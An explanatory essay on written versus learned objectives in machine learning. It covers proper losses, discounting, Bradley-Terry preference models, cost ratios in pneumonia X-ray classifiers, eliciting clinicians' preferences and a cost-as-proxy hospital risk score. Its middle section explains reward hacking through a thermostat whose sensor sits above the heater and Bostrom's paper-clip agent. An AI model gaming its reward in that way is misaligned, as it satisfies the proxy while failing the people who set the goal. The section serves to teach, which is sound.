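# Writing down a loss or reward function versus learning it from human preferences

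## Loss functions, reward functions and the two ways of obtaining one

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting it, usually in many small steps, to lower or raise a number computed by a function that scores what the system does. For a spam filter, the function might count the messages that end up in the wrong folder. A program that plays a video game can use the game's own score. A chat assistant has no such ready-made score, so the companies that build assistants ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second program to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the score.

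In these examples, designers either write down the objective before training or estimate it from what people choose, compare or demonstrate. Writing it down is the older method. The idea of a loss function goes back to Laplace, and Abraham Wald brought it back into statistics in the mid-twentieth century. Estimating an objective from people's preferences was a research topic for years before the public saw its results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT. Both methods can fail, and they tend to fail in different ways.

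### Loss, and when a loss makes honesty the best policy

A *loss function* assigns a number to each prediction or decision based on the actual outcome, with higher numbers for worse results. For example, a forecast of a dry day might have a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The *expected loss* is the average loss over all the cases the system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. A forecaster who is wrong one day in five has an expected loss of 0.2 under this rule. Training lowers the average loss on past cases, and the designers hope that future cases will resemble them.

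Choosing a loss function means deciding which errors matter and how much. Squared error, probably the most common loss for predicting a quantity, penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. Someone who uses it to predict travel times to the airport treats ten minutes early and ten minutes late as equally bad, perhaps without noticing, even though arriving a minute after the gate closes means missing the plane.

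Many systems produce a probability instead of a verdict, and here the designers need a further property. They want the average loss to be lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Statisticians call a loss with this property *proper*. The standard example is the log loss. If the forecaster states a probability q of rain, the cost is −ln q when it rains and −ln(1 − q) when it does not, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong is very expensive. Let the true probability of rain be p. Then the expected loss is

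L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and positive when q is above p. The average loss is therefore lowest when q equals p. For example, if the real chance of rain is 0.2, the average loss is 0.500 for a forecast of 0.2, 0.545 for a forecast of 0.1, and 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5.

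Not every sensible-looking loss behaves this way. One example is the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 − q when it rains and q when it stays dry. The expected loss is then p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, and with p = 0.2 its lowest point is at q = 0. The honest forecast of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.32, while a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of only 0.2. A system trained on this loss would learn to be falsely certain. Lambert points out the same problem in learning from preferences, where raising the average probability that a model gives to people's actual answers is a different goal from raising the average logarithm of that probability. Maximising the average probability is the same as minimising the plain-distance loss.

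Minimizing a proper loss produces correct probabilities, given enough data and a flexible enough model, but it doesn't ensure that the event being predicted matters to anyone.

### Reward, return and policy

A loss suits a system that makes one prediction at a time. For a system that acts repeatedly, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* (a program that picks actions) learns by trial and error. A *reward function* assigns a number to the agent's actions or their results. In Lambert's example, a thermostat should keep a room at 70°F, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of that target and 0 otherwise.

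A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The thermostat might learn the policy "turn the heater on below 70°F, otherwise off." A language model's policy is the rule it uses to pick its words.

The *return* is the total reward over a stretch of time. If four successive readings are 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the return is 2. Researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

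G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the thermostat's return drops to about 1.54. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows how γ affects an agent's preference for faster routes. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the faster route has a slightly higher return. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all random outcomes. Chat assistants are a simpler case because the usual set-up treats a whole answer as one action with one reward and no discounting.

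A reward is a loss with its sign flipped, so the two differ little mathematically. The practical difference is that an agent's actions change what happens next. A rain forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, but an agent can move into situations where the reward is high, including ones its designers never imagined.

The reward hypothesis claims that a single number, the expected sum of rewards, can capture everything people mean by a goal. Murphy is noncommittal, saying that it depends on what one counts as goals and purposes. He illustrates a practical difficulty with an agent in the video game Minecraft that is meant to shear a sheep for wool. It may not be clear from a single frame whether the agent has done so, so a reward computed from the current moment is not enough. The researchers trained a model on a large collection of videos with accompanying text, then used it to score the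 last several frames against the goal in words.

### What people want, what training optimises, and what the evaluation measures

Three different things go by the name of "the objective" in ordinary talk, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The *intended objective* is what the designers or the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the thermostat, it is presumably that the people in the house are comfortable and can pay the heating bill. The *function optimised* is the rule that training uses, here one point for each reading within two degrees of 70. The measure somebody uses to judge the result afterwards might be the number of complaints from the household, or the gas bill.

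Temperature is a *proxy* for comfort, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the intended objective. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are fine. A *misspecification* is a difference between the function optimised and the intended objective that changes which behaviour counts as best. Leaving out the cost of fuel is a misspecification, because the highest-scoring policy then heats an empty house all night. Giving the thermostat 10 points per reading instead of 1 leaves the best policy unchanged, so it is not a misspecification.

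Suppose the temperature sensor hangs directly above the heater. A policy of short bursts of heat keeps the sensor at 70 and collects full reward while the far end of the room stays cold. This is *reward hacking*, scoring highly on the function being optimised while failing the intended objective. In the textbook example, which Murphy credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent rewarded for the number of paper clips it makes turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory, because the user forgot to add any other constraint. The thermostat example is far less dramatic but closer to the recorded cases. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

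With the badly placed sensor, the reward would climb to its maximum during training and stay there, so training would appear to have succeeded. Only a different measurement, such as a second thermometer or a person feeling cold, would reveal the failure. It therefore matters a great deal whether the evaluation is independent of the function that training optimised.

### Writing the function down

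The first way to obtain an objective is for a designer to specify it before training. Lambert describes the standard reinforcement-learning set-up as one in which the reward is a static part of the environment that the person building the agent cannot change. This makes it easier to compare algorithms on the same task, but somebody still had to write the reward. In CartPole, a classic exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the agent gets 1 point for every step on which the pole leans no more than 12 degrees and the cart stays on its track. That rule is the complete objective, and anyone can quickly read, dispute or correct it.

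Such *written objectives* take little compute to evaluate and are easy to inspect. But the designer has to think of everything that matters in every situation the agent will reach, and may leave something out. Even a correct function can be hard to learn from when it is zero almost everywhere, so designers often add intermediate rewards as hints. This practice, known as reward shaping, has its own risks.

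### Estimating it from what people do

The second way produces a *learned objective*, which designers estimate from human behaviour. They can ask a person which of two options is better (a comparison), ask for a score (a rating), observe what the person picks when left alone (a choice), or have the person perform the task (a demonstration). In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that a robot can interpret all four kinds of data in the same way, as evidence about one unknown reward function.

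Their recipe has two steps. They first work out which options the person was choosing from, including unstated ones. They then match each option to something the robot could do, so that it has a reward. For example, the sentence "avoid the rug" has no reward itself, so they match it to a path around the rug, which does. The table lists some of their readings, where a trajectory is a course of behaviour from start to finish.

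| What the person does | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | The trajectories themselves |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectories themselves |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
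| Switches the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that fits the setting | Any trajectory consistent with the words |
| Praises or punishes | Praise, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Writes a reward function | Every function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |

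The person picks well but not perfectly. Jeon and colleagues model this by making the probability of an option grow exponentially with its reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the available options c′. The number β stands for how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly every time. The robot then works backwards by Bayes' rule. It starts with a spread of candidate reward functions and shifts its belief towards those under which the observed choices were likely. Evidence of different kinds combines by multiplication, provided that each piece is independent of the others once the reward is given.

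In a small simulated room with a rug, a person compares two paths to a goal and prefers the one that goes around the rug to the one that crosses it. This comparison rules out every reward function in which walking on the rug is good, but leaves the value of reaching the goal open. A demonstration of the same path rules out more, because the person also passed up all the paths that never reach the goal. When Jeon and colleagues let the robot request whichever type of feedback would be most informative, it requested demonstrations first, while it knew little, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. They tested this only in a few environments.

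The last row of the table bears directly on the choice between writing a reward function and learning one. A designer picks a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Many other functions would have produced the same behaviour in those situations but quite different behaviour elsewhere. A robot can treat the written function as evidence, one more human choice to learn from. It then stays uncertain which of these functions is right and can be careful in unfamiliar situations.

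This view is attractive, but an engineer who writes a reward function will normally just have the system maximise it. Jeon and colleagues also acknowledge that not all feedback fits their scheme, and that when nobody has spelled out the options, the robot may guess them wrongly and draw the wrong conclusion. They add that if the robot's model of the person is bad enough, it can arrive at a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Designers and users may also want different things, which raises the question of whose choices count, and Jeon and colleagues leave open the ethics of combining many people's preferences.

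### The Bradley-Terry formula

Reduce the choice to two options, set β to 1, and the formula above becomes the one that underlies most learning from comparisons. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Each option has a reward, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B has a reward of 2, the difference is 1, and the model's probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. This means it predicts that about 73 of 100 people, or one person on about 73 of 100 occasions, will pick A. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

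The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant k to every reward does not change any predicted preference, because (r_A + k) − (r_B + k) = r_A − r_B. Rewards of 3 and 2 fit the data as well as rewards of 103 and 102, or of −7 and −8. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

For a chat assistant, the constant is also harmless in the next stage, when the reward is used to train the policy, because every answer gets exactly one reward. But if an episode can end early, adding a constant at each step can change which policy is best. In CartPole, for example, subtracting 2 points at every step changes the reward for each step of balancing from 1 to −1, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible.

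The formula is an assumption about people, and Lambert calls it no more than a useful approximation. No set of rewards can describe someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the three differences in reward would all have to be positive and yet add up to zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a subtler problem. A learned reward function that fits people's comparisons well may still work poorly for training an agent, yet researchers tacitly assume that this surrogate leads to the same best policy as the true reward.

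### Four questions about any trained system

Someone judging whether a system's objective was good can start with what its designers wrote. Designers always write some part of it, even when the reward is learned from comparisons, because they write the question that raters answer and choose the loss that fits the reward to those answers.

Designers who learn a loss or reward function from human preferences must choose what to learn and from whom. A few dozen paid raters, a product's users and a hospital's patients may give different answers to the same question, and the learned function will reflect the views of whoever was asked.

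Then, what did anyone check the result against? The most useful answer is a measurement that played no part in training.

The last question is how hard the designers optimised. A proxy that works well for ordinary behaviours can fail on the extreme ones that a powerful search finds, so a function that is safe under light training may be harmful under heavy training. *Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point at which performance on the intended objective starts to fall. Lambert describes the usual safeguard for language models as a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. The designers also have to write this penalty and choose its strength.

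## Chest X-rays: setting the cost of a missed diagnosis

Software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays can make two kinds of error. A false positive means treating a healthy patient unnecessarily. A false negative, or miss, leaves a sick patient untreated, and that patient may die. Hardly anyone thinks these errors are equally bad, but the usual loss functions for classification weight them equally.

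Suppose the hospital decides that a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is the main example in *Misaligned by Design* (2025), in which the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues study whether engineers who build such a ratio into training get what they expect.

### From a cost ratio to a decision rule

Give a false alarm a cost of 1, a miss a cost of 99, and a correct decision a cost of 0. Let p be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, given the X-ray. If the doctor treats, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If the doctor does not treat, the only possible mistake is a miss, and the expected cost is 99p. Treating is the cheaper choice when

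99p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/100.

So the hospital should treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%, even though most patients just above that threshold are healthy. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. It is 50% when the costs are equal, and 10% when a missed diagnosis costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

Correct decisions can also have costs, since antibiotics have side effects even in patients who need them, but the same rule applies. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that any table of four costs (treat or not, sick or healthy) reduces to a single number, as long as the right decision always costs less than the wrong one. The number depends only on how much worse each mistake is than the right decision for the same patient. If treatment costs 1 for everybody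 and an untreated pneumonia costs 100, a miss is 99 worse than treating and a false alarm is 1 worse than not treating, so the threshold is again 1%.

Pauker and Kassirer described this rule for doctors in 1975 as the *therapeutic threshold*, the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. Clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

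### Two places to put the ratio

An engineer can apply the ratio after training or during it. To apply it afterward, she trains the model with the ordinary log loss, which is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The hospital then treats every patient whose predicted probability of pneumonia is above 1%. To apply it during training, she multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. This is called class weighting, and it means the model's output can no longer be read directly as the probability of pneumonia.

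Under the weighted log loss, a patient whose true probability is p contributes on average −99p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s), where s is the model's output. Setting the slope to zero gives the output with the lowest loss:

s = 99p / (99p + (1 − p)).

For a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia, the numerator is 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 and the denominator is 4.95 + 0.95 = 5.90, so the best output for the weighted model is about 0.84. The ordinary model outputs 5%, and the hospital treats because this is above the 1% threshold. The weighted model outputs 84%, and the hospital treats because this is above the 50% threshold. The formula gives exactly 0.5 at p = 0.01, so the two methods lead to the same decision for every patient, provided both models have learned equally well.

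The ordinary model is more convenient. The weighted model's 84% is not the patient's chance of having pneumonia, and it would badly mislead a doctor who read it that way. An engineer can correct it by dividing the two outputs by their weights and rescaling them to add up to 1, but the ordinary model needs no correction. If the hospital later decides that the ratio should be 50, it can keep the ordinary model and move the threshold to about 2%, whereas the weighted model would need either retraining or a correction.

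Class weighting is still common, and the reasoning is natural. If misses matter 99 times as much, a model trained with that weighting should learn to avoid them. Autor and colleagues set out to test what they call the *aligned learning premise*, the idea that training on people's real objective gives better results by that objective.

### What happened when they trained both ways

The X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest images, which software had labelled with up to fourteen diseases each. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label, including "No Finding", and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. They followed the method of an existing X-ray system, CheXNeXt, and trained a 121-layer network that had already been trained to recognise everyday photographs. Each training run passed through the data 40 times. In separate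 experiments, they gave a weight of 99 to pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In another, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency.

With this many classes, the rule is to multiply each class's probability by its weight and pick the class with the largest product, rather than use a single threshold. Suppose a patient has a 0.8% chance of pneumonia, a 60% chance of no finding and a 39.2% chance of infiltration. Pneumonia has the largest product, 0.008 × 99 = 0.792, so the rule picks it even though it is the least likely of the three.

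To test whether the result held beyond X-rays, they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and put the weight of 99 on the hardest class in each set, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran every experiment five times with each method because training is partly random. They also scaled the weights so that a model that had learned nothing would start with the same loss under both methods.

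They then judged both methods by the weighted loss, which weighted training minimises, after converting the ordinary model's probabilities with the formula above. They also computed a *classification utility*, which credits each correct label with the weight of its class and so measures final decisions instead of probabilities. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
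|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

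Weighting afterwards gave the lower average loss in every row. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower, and the ordinary model was ahead after every pass through the data in every run. In every experiment except infiltration, the ordinary model's worst run beat the best run of weighted training. A hospital that had built its ratio into the loss would have ended up with a worse model by its own standard, and it could not have detected this from the falling training loss. It would have had to train a second model the other way and score both on the same images.

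The decisions improved less than the probabilities. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, the average utility was the same to three decimal places, and for cats it rose by only 0.001. Autor and colleagues expected this, because a better probability changes the decision only if it crosses the boundary between two labels.

A hospital still has to account for costs. When Autor and colleagues scored the ordinary pneumonia model without converting its probabilities, it did worse than the model from weighted training. In these experiments, applying the cost ratio after training worked better than applying it during training.

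### Choosing and learning

Their explanation is that a single loss function governs both how a classifier learns the probability of each disease and how it chooses an output from what it has learned. Weighting corrects the choice, they argue, but weakens what they call the incentive to learn. In training, that incentive is the slope of the loss, which is small where better knowledge barely lowers the loss.

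Suppose a half-trained yes-or-no classifier can't tell apart a group of patients who each have a 35% chance of pneumonia. By reading the images better, it could split them into equal halves with chances of 20% and 50%. Learning this split lowers the average loss by 0.051 under the ordinary log loss. If pneumonia cases are instead weighted 99 times as heavily as the others, with the weights scaled to average 1, the best outputs for the two halves are nearly the same, at 96% and 99%, and learning the split lowers the average loss by only 0.003.

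The effect reverses at very low probabilities. Splitting a group at 1% into halves at 0% and 2% lowers the ordinary loss by 0.0070 and the weighted loss by 0.0087. A hospital would seem to want this, because its threshold is 1% and it will treat patients at 20% and at 50% the same way. Autor and colleagues acknowledge the reversal and allow that weighted training might do well where the early stages of learning are very easy. Reading X-rays is presumably not such a case, because a network must learn what diseased lungs look like before it can separate a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. The weighted loss gives it less help with that first step.

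This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Converting the ordinary model's output amounts to adding a constant, ln 99, to its score for pneumonia. The weighted network could have learned that constant itself, so with unlimited data and perfect training, weighting afterwards could never do better. The result must therefore come from imperfect training on limited data. A simpler explanation may be that pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 200, and giving each of these a weight of 99 makes the model depend heavily on a few images and their quirks.

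Autor and colleagues discuss a similar statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are often more precise. They reply that ordinary training should then have won without any conversion, but it didn't. This reply isn't conclusive, because unconverted probabilities would score badly on the weighted loss however precise they were, since they estimate a different quantity from the one that loss rewards.

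The reported figures also overstate how well both methods perform, because they come from the best point in each run, chosen using the test images. The test set held only about 50 pneumonia images, and repeating the training doesn't fix that. The most important caution for a hospital with a simple treat-or-not decision is that the large gains came with many classes. Three of the four researchers had previously studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found an effect in the same direction, but it was economically small. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that the stage at which costs were introduced made little difference, and for two classes that still seems about right.

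The practical advice to train with an ordinary proper loss and apply the costs afterwards is still sound. This approach did at least as well on average in every experiment, and it lets a doctor see and change the ratio.

### Where does the 99 come from?

Autor and colleagues present 99 as a hypothetical weight that medical ethics might dictate, without claiming it is the right number. They also give a reason unrelated to ethics. Pneumonia made up about 1% of the images in an earlier X-ray training set, and a weight of 99 makes a class that rare count as much as all the other images combined. Engineers often weight rare classes this way so that the model learns to detect them.

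The two reasons lead to the same line of code, but the weight means something different in each case. Weighting by rarity trains the model as though half of all patients had pneumonia. If only 1% do, that is right only when a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Someone who inherits the code can't tell from the number whether a doctor chose it or it was calculated from how common pneumonia was in the data.

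Medicine has no agreed figure for the cost of a missed diagnosis. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that, despite several attempts, there is no consensus on how to determine the therapeutic threshold. The threshold varies with the disease and with how ill the patient is, and clinicians and informed patients weigh the same harms differently.

One approach is to give clinicians written cases and see how probable the disease must be before they treat. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* cites an earlier study that did this and put the threshold for treating influenza at 55%; the paper's own estimate was similar. If the only options were to treat or not, a 55% threshold would mean that a missed case is about 0.8 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. That probably understates how bad a miss is, because the clinicians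 could also seek more information, and someone with that option will want to be surer before treating outright. Still, 0.8 is far below 99, so the ratio for one lung infection can't be used for another.

### Inferring the ratio from decisions

Another option is to infer the costs from doctors' decisions about real patients. Researchers look for the costs that would make those decisions optimal, a method called *inverse decision theory*. Laidlaw and Russell worked out when it succeeds and how many observed decisions it requires.

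They scale the two costs to add up to 1, writing c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. A doctor who minimises expected cost then treats whenever the probability of disease is at least c, so her costs can be worked out from the lowest probability at which she would treat. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, c is 0.01.

Suppose an observer knows the probability of pneumonia for each of five patients. The doctor sends home the patients at 0.2% and 0.6%, and treats those at 1.3%, 4% and 60%. Her threshold for treatment, c, must therefore lie between 0.6% and 1.3%. She regards a miss as (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false alarm, which is somewhere between 76 and 166 times. Only the patients at 0.6% and 1.3% determine this range. The patient at 60% adds nothing, since a doctor with a ratio of 2 to 1 would have treated him too.

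An observer therefore learns the most from uncertain cases. If every patient were certainly sick or certainly healthy, all sensible doctors would make the same decisions, and an observer could not learn how they weigh a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, however many decisions they made. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this limit applies to every method of inference. They found the result somewhat surprising because earlier researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer.

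They also give a sufficient number of decisions. To find the threshold to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c ε is the share of patients who fall within ε of the threshold on each side. Say that 2% of patients lie within half a percentage point above the threshold and another 2% within half a point below it. For 95% confidence, the observer needs ln(40)/0.02, or about 185 decisions. If only 0.2% lie on each side, the number rises to about 1,850. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method could do much better in general.

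An uncertainty of half a percentage point either way around a threshold of 1% gives a range from 0.5% to 1.5%, which corresponds to cost ratios from 199 down to 66. Very lopsided costs are hard to infer from behaviour because a small shift in the threshold means a large change in the ratio.

An observer can use the same method to check whether a doctor treats groups of patients alike, by estimating the threshold separately for, say, patients with and without insurance. If the thresholds differ, the doctor is weighing the same mistakes differently for each group.

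All of this assumes that the observer knows each patient's probability of disease, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true. The probabilities would have to come from a statistical model, and one trained with an ordinary proper loss is a natural candidate. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, but behavioural economists have found that people often don't.

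### When the doctors themselves make mistakes

Doctors miss things and work in a hurry. Suppose a patient's full record implies a 5% chance of disease, but a busy emergency doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, which on their own suggest 0.5%. She sends the patient home. An observer with the full record would conclude that her threshold is above 5%, meaning she considers a miss less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But she acted on an estimate of 0.5%, so she could consider a miss 99 times as bad and still send the patient home.

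Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can fix this if he knows which information the doctor used. He calculates each patient's probability from that information alone and looks for the threshold as before, and the number of decisions he needs follows the same formula. If he doesn't know what she ignored, he has to work that out too, which takes an extra technical assumption and many more decisions. Halving the error can then require four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If he knows only that her decisions are close to optimal, and not how they go wrong, even infinitely many decisions may not reveal the ratio.

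Evidence from radiologists suggests that the problem is serious. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found that radiologists differ widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia. The standard interpretation would be that their preferences differ, with some more worried than others about missing a case. But among equally skilled radiologists with similar patients, those who diagnose pneumonia more often should miss fewer cases.

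The analysis covered 4.67 million chest X-rays taken in the emergency rooms of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 1999 and 2015, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The hospitals assigned cases to radiologists at random, so differences between radiologists did not simply reflect differences between their patients. The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient whom the radiologist had cleared came back within ten days and then tested positive. The radiologists with the highest diagnosis rates also missed the most cases, which is the opposite of what would happen if radiologists differed only in caution, so their skill must differ too.

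Health Imaging, a trade publication, quotes the researchers' conclusion that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm. A less skilled radiologist who weighs the two errors as her colleagues do will therefore diagnose pneumonia more often, because she can confidently rule it out in fewer patients. Anyone who inferred her preferences from her diagnosis rate alone would overestimate how much worse she considers a missed case than a false alarm.

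*The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that if doctors differed mainly in preferences, bringing those into line with the true costs of each error could improve results. If they differ mainly in skill, pushing everyone towards the same diagnosis rate may do harm. A software developer could train a model to imitate the radiologists, but it would copy their mistakes along with their values. A developer who inferred only their cost ratio could combine it with better probabilities.

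### Asking which classifier is better

A developer who can talk to doctors doesn't have to infer everything from their decisions. Asking for the ratio outright is unpromising, since people are poor at putting numbers on such things. Comparisons are easier, but asking whether to treat a patient who has pneumonia only confirms that treatment is right. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, show that comparing decisions on one case at a time cannot reveal how much worse a mistake on one case is than a mistake on another. To learn that, the developer has to ask about several cases at once, such as whether it is worse to miss one patient's pneumonia or to treat thirty healthy people. Questions that cover more cases make it possible to learn a better system from the answers, but they are harder for people to answer.

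*Metric elicitation* extends this to all the patients at once. A doctor compares the results of two classifiers on the same population and says which classifier she prefers. The results for each classifier form a *confusion matrix*, which gives the numbers of pneumonias caught, pneumonias missed, healthy patients treated and healthy patients left untreated. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) showed how to choose the comparisons so that few are needed.

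A simplified version finds our hospital's ratio in five questions. We assume the ratio lies between 1 and 1,024. In every question, classifier B catches 10 more pneumonias than classifier A but raises more false alarms. If B raises 320 more and the doctor still prefers it, she considers one miss worse than 32 false alarms. Each new question tests the geometric midpoint of the remaining range. The table shows the answers of a doctor whose true ratio is 99.

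| Extra false alarms from B | Doctor prefers | Ratio must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | B | 32 and 1,024 |
| 1,810 | A | 32 and 181 |
| 760 | B | 76 and 181 |
| 1,170 | A | 76 and 117 |
| 945 | B | 94 and 117 |

The questions in the real procedure can't use arbitrary numbers, because they have to be about classifiers that somebody could build from the data. Hiranandani and colleagues describe the two costs by an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, where 45 degrees means equal costs. The best classifier for each angle is the ordinary model with the right threshold. As the angle increases, the doctor's approval of these classifiers rises to a single peak and then falls. In each round, she compares neighbouring classifiers from five evenly spaced angles, and the procedure keeps the half of the range that contains her favourite. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no procedure can work with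 fundamentally fewer questions.

The procedure also tolerates some mistakes. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the doctor may answer wrongly only when two classifiers are nearly equal in value to her. The error in the recovered costs then stays within a limit that depends on how large a difference in value she can misjudge. The assumption does not cover a doctor who consistently misreads a table of error counts.

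In tests of the method, a computer program stood in for the doctor and answered according to costs fixed in advance. The search recovered these costs almost exactly on artificial data. It was less accurate on real data, because a small sample offers only a limited choice of classifiers. On a breast cancer data set with 569 records, it failed to come within 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) of the true angle in 79% of trials. With a looser tolerance of 0.11 radians, it failed in 7% or 43% of trials, depending on a setting of the underlying model. It did better on a data set with 19,020 records.

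The tests used cost ratios no higher than about 6 to 1, far below the hospital's. A ratio of 99 to 1 corresponds to an angle of 0.58 degrees, at the edge of the range. Even the strictest tolerance in the tests was too coarse to distinguish 99 to 1 from 33 to 1, or from the view that no number of false alarms could outweigh a single miss. A search in multiples, as in the table above, would suit a case like pneumonia better.

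*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) describes what its authors believed to be the first implementation of the method, a web page that displayed pairs of confusion matrices as pictures and chose each question based on the previous answers. Ten subjects used it, and the researchers recovered a cost ratio for each. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) describes a similar study set in cancer diagnosis and calls it preliminary, a way to check the assumptions and the workflow. Ten people are enough for those checks but too few to set a hospital's policy.

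Laidlaw and Russell have a more basic worry about asking, which is that people may judge a risk differently when they read about it than when they face it in practice. A doctor who accepts 945 false alarms when asked might not order the treatments on the ward. The obvious test would be to estimate the same doctors' ratios from their answers and from their decisions, and compare them.

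## Patient risk scores: health-care cost as a stand-in for illness

In the pneumonia case, everyone agreed on what the classifier should predict, and the difficulty was weighing its mistakes. Designers also have to choose what a system predicts, and no weighting of errors can fix a bad choice. A much-studied example is a commercial risk score that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care.

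The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on software to rank the candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had the scores, the data used to produce them and records of the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely see together. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

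The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict what the patient's medical care would cost the following year. The hospital then treated predicted cost as a measure of need.

### Why cost looked like a sensible target

A programme like this should enrol the patients who would benefit most from it. Identifying them means estimating the effect of the extra care, or how each patient would do with it compared with without it, which past records don't show directly. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and developers used future cost as a proxy for need.

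There were sensible reasons for both steps. Sicker patients cost more on average, and hospitals ran the programme partly to save money, so it made sense to look for expensive patients. Cost was also easier to measure, because insurers already record every payment, while illness has many dimensions and no agreed scale. (Social media companies have the same reason to count clicks.) Predicting cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it scored them on how well they predicted cost.

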